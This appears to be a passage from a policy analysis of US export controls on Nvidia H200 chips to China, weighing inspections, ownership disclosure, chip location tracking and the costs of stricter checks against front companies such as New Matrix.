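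The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that a significant minority stake or other significant ties, such as overlapping boards, should prompt extra checks. This part of the rule comes closest to covering New Matrix. If the two owners turned out to be directors of Wise Road companies, Nvidia would have had to treat that as a warning sign. But Nvidia would only have had to ask questions, and New Matrix could have answered them falsely.

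Officials can also add a company to the Entity List by name, even if listed parties own less than half of it or none of it. Someone has to notice the company first, and then a majority of the interdepartmental committee has to agree that "specific and articulable facts" point to a significant risk. This would be the most direct remedy if officials came to share the analysts' view of New Matrix, and it doesn't depend on the affiliates rule.

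### Visiting before and after shipment

Under a 2004 understanding, American officials can inspect a Chinese company only on visits that China's commerce ministry arranges and its officials attend. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy that if a foreign government held up a visit for 60 days, BIS would move to put the company on the Unverified List, which is for parties it has been unable to check. After another 60 days, it would move to put the company on the Entity List. China then allowed more visits, and that December BIS took more than twenty Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

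That pressure may work less well for the H200. Beijing has been limiting imports of the chip, so it would lose little if Washington refused a licence because Beijing had blocked a visit. For the same reason, a visit before approval is better than one afterwards, because BIS can wait to approve the licence while the company that wants the chips has to persuade its own government to cooperate.

Advance notice also gives a front company time to prepare. New Matrix could have rented desks and hired a receptionist for the day. A server workshop is harder to fake because it needs racks, test equipment, a high-capacity power supply and staff who can explain what they do. Inspectors should ask to see the work being done as well as the office.

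An inspector who visited Maginfra might wrongly clear it. Its reported server imports from Malaysia suggest that it has a warehouse and employees somewhere. An inspector who saw them would rightly conclude that Maginfra was a real business, but would learn little about whether it was acting for Inspur.

Private investigators can read a building's directory without the ministry's consent, but their work in China carries risks. In 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of the American due diligence firm Mintz Group and detained five of its local staff.

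After shipment, the best place to look is the data centre of the customer who ordered the servers. Inspectors would need to see only a sample of the machines. A customer with the full allowance would have 75,000 H200s in 9,375 servers. If the assembler kept back 100 of those servers and inspectors asked to see 50, chosen at random by serial number, they would have about a 42% chance of picking at least one that was missing. If they asked to see 300, or about 3% of the total, the chance would rise to 96%.

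Checking servers by serial number only works if the inspectors choose the serial numbers. A customer who chooses which racks to show can hide the fact that servers are missing. A customer may have no reason to do this if the assembler stole its chips, but a customer taking part in the scheme would.

### Naming the ultimate owners

BIS could amend the January rule to require the exporter to name every person who ultimately owns or controls each party to the sale. This would have given officials the names of New Matrix's two owners, and they could then have searched Chinese records for the owners' other companies.

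A front company determined to hide its real owner would name someone else. China has required many companies to report their real owners since November 2024, but the register is not public. US officials would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell Nvidia, or ask the Chinese government for help.

Disclosure would be useful even if some companies lied, because a false answer to a direct question would give BIS clear grounds for treating the licence as void. The form would need to cover more than share ownership to be much use against Maginfra. Questions about jointly held patents, managers' previous employers and the source of the company's money would be more likely to reveal its reported links with Inspur.

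### A chip's location doesn't identify its user

Nvidia's location software combines reports from the chip with measurements of how long signals take to travel, according to Tom's Hardware. Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Real networks add delays, so the estimate is rough.

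Timing-based location checks are precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. They are much less useful for the licensed H200s, which are supposed to be in China. New Matrix's registered address is in Beijing and Inspur is based in Jinan, less than 400 kilometres away, so timing alone might not show which city a server is in.

Nvidia could do better by also recording which company's network each chip reports from. It would then have reason to follow up if a server registered to Alibaba started reporting from another network. But the owner could disconnect the server from the internet, as many military and research laboratories would do anyway. Nvidia also planned to offer the software on Blackwell chips first, and it maintains that it can't shut a chip down remotely.

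Verifying a chip's location does not reveal who is using it remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai company that used chips operated by an Indonesian company in Jakarta. Location software would have correctly placed the chips in Jakarta. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time. If each chip has the B200's score, the 2,300 chips total nearly seven times the threshold in the November rule, so the data centre would now probably need a licence. The licensing office would then learn about the user from the contract.

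Beijing may not let Chinese customers run the location software. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely. Beijing has since questioned whether the location software is a backdoor. If Washington made the software a condition of every H200 licence, Beijing might stop the imports.

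### Two Chinese-owned companies in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on 25 November, tested a different kind of check, based on where a buyer is registered. The story, which introduces its findings with the words "It's not just Megaspeed", is part of the wider scrutiny that followed the Megaspeed affair and does not concern the H200 licences. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026), the US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

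One of the two is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, summarises what CBS found:

- Nvidia's filings count sales to RiCloud as domestic, but its parent company, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen.
- Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a college run by the Chinese military.
- RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated.
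- This year it agreed to lease 300 servers with Blackwell-generation chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky.

The other company is Aivres, which has Nvidia's highest partnership tier. In its headline, *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) calls the companies a "workaround" for export controls. That claim goes further than the ownership records, which show who could benefit from the chips but not that anyone set up RiCloud to evade the rules.

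Both companies pass a check on place of registration, because a sale inside the United States is not an export. They would also pass the affiliates rule if it were in force, because it exempts American companies regardless of who owns them, and Yuxing is not reported to be on the Entity List.

Checking the ultimate parent works much better for RiCloud, because the location of Yuxing's headquarters is publicly known. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule applies this test to the customers of foreign data centres. The result for Aivres is less clear. A 33% shareholder is not obviously a parent, and Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators claim, without citing any official announcement, that a different state-owned company now controls Aivres.

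None of this would have helped with New Matrix, which was openly Chinese. RiCloud's newness and unusual customer are more relevant, because they would justify a closer look at a company wherever it is registered. New Matrix was also very young when Nvidia put it forward. Officials could, for example, require extra checks on any party less than two years old. That would delay some honest start-ups, but it would harm them less than a refusal.

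### What would stricter checks cost?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that suspending the affiliates rule for a year would result in 245 fewer licence applications, or about one per working day. Most of the rule's burden would fall on exporters, who could no longer rely on the government's list of names and would have to trace the owners of their foreign customers, even when selling products far less sensitive than AI chips. BIS acknowledged that this would take more time and money, especially where ownership records are poor, but expected companies that already do such searches for Treasury sanctions to adapt more easily.

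The diplomatic harm may be greater. China has now timed its own concession to match the suspension, so if the rule returns, China could reimpose controls on the 16 American entities.

Checking the approved H200 companies would be much cheaper, because there are only about two dozen. Even at $100,000 per company, thoroughly investigating 24 would cost $2.4 million, or 0.1% of the $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter. These checks would not require the affiliates rule and would annoy Beijing much less.

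Washington could also reduce the number of companies it has to trust by having an established manufacturer assemble H200s into servers in the United States before export. The chips already pass through the country for testing. Chinese customers would lose some choice over the server design, and American assembly would probably cost more. Some risk would remain, since Senator Tim Scott's orders to preserve documents in the smuggling inquiry cover Super Micro, a large American server maker.

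### The case that no check is enough

Critics of the sales can argue that looking for front companies is the wrong approach, because a genuine company can pass chips on as easily as a front. At least 23 of the more than 120 partners Nvidia lists in China have won contracts with buyers on the Entity List since 2022, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. The buyers included subsidiaries of large defence contractors and a unit of the People's Liberation Army. The records do not show that every deal involved Nvidia products, but they do show that genuine companies with real offices do business with buyers Washington wants to exclude.

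Small purchases are also easy to hide. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that tracks sanctions violations, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Buyers often buried Nvidia chips in large orders for many different products. China's national intelligence law also requires companies to support state intelligence work, so even Alibaba might be unable to refuse a request for computing power.

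These arguments are persuasive against any promise that no licensed chip will reach the military, but they are weaker as arguments against checking. A check that missed a few dozen chips would still be worth having if it stopped an assembler from diverting thousands. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, while a single licensed buyer can be allowed 75,000 chips.

Banning H200 sales to China would not make the checks unnecessary either. Washington already bars Blackwell sales there, and officials still have to work out whether a buyer in California or Singapore is acting for someone else. With a ban, they would not have to vet New Matrix for a licence, but anyone behind it could still look for chips through a new company in a country where sales are legal.
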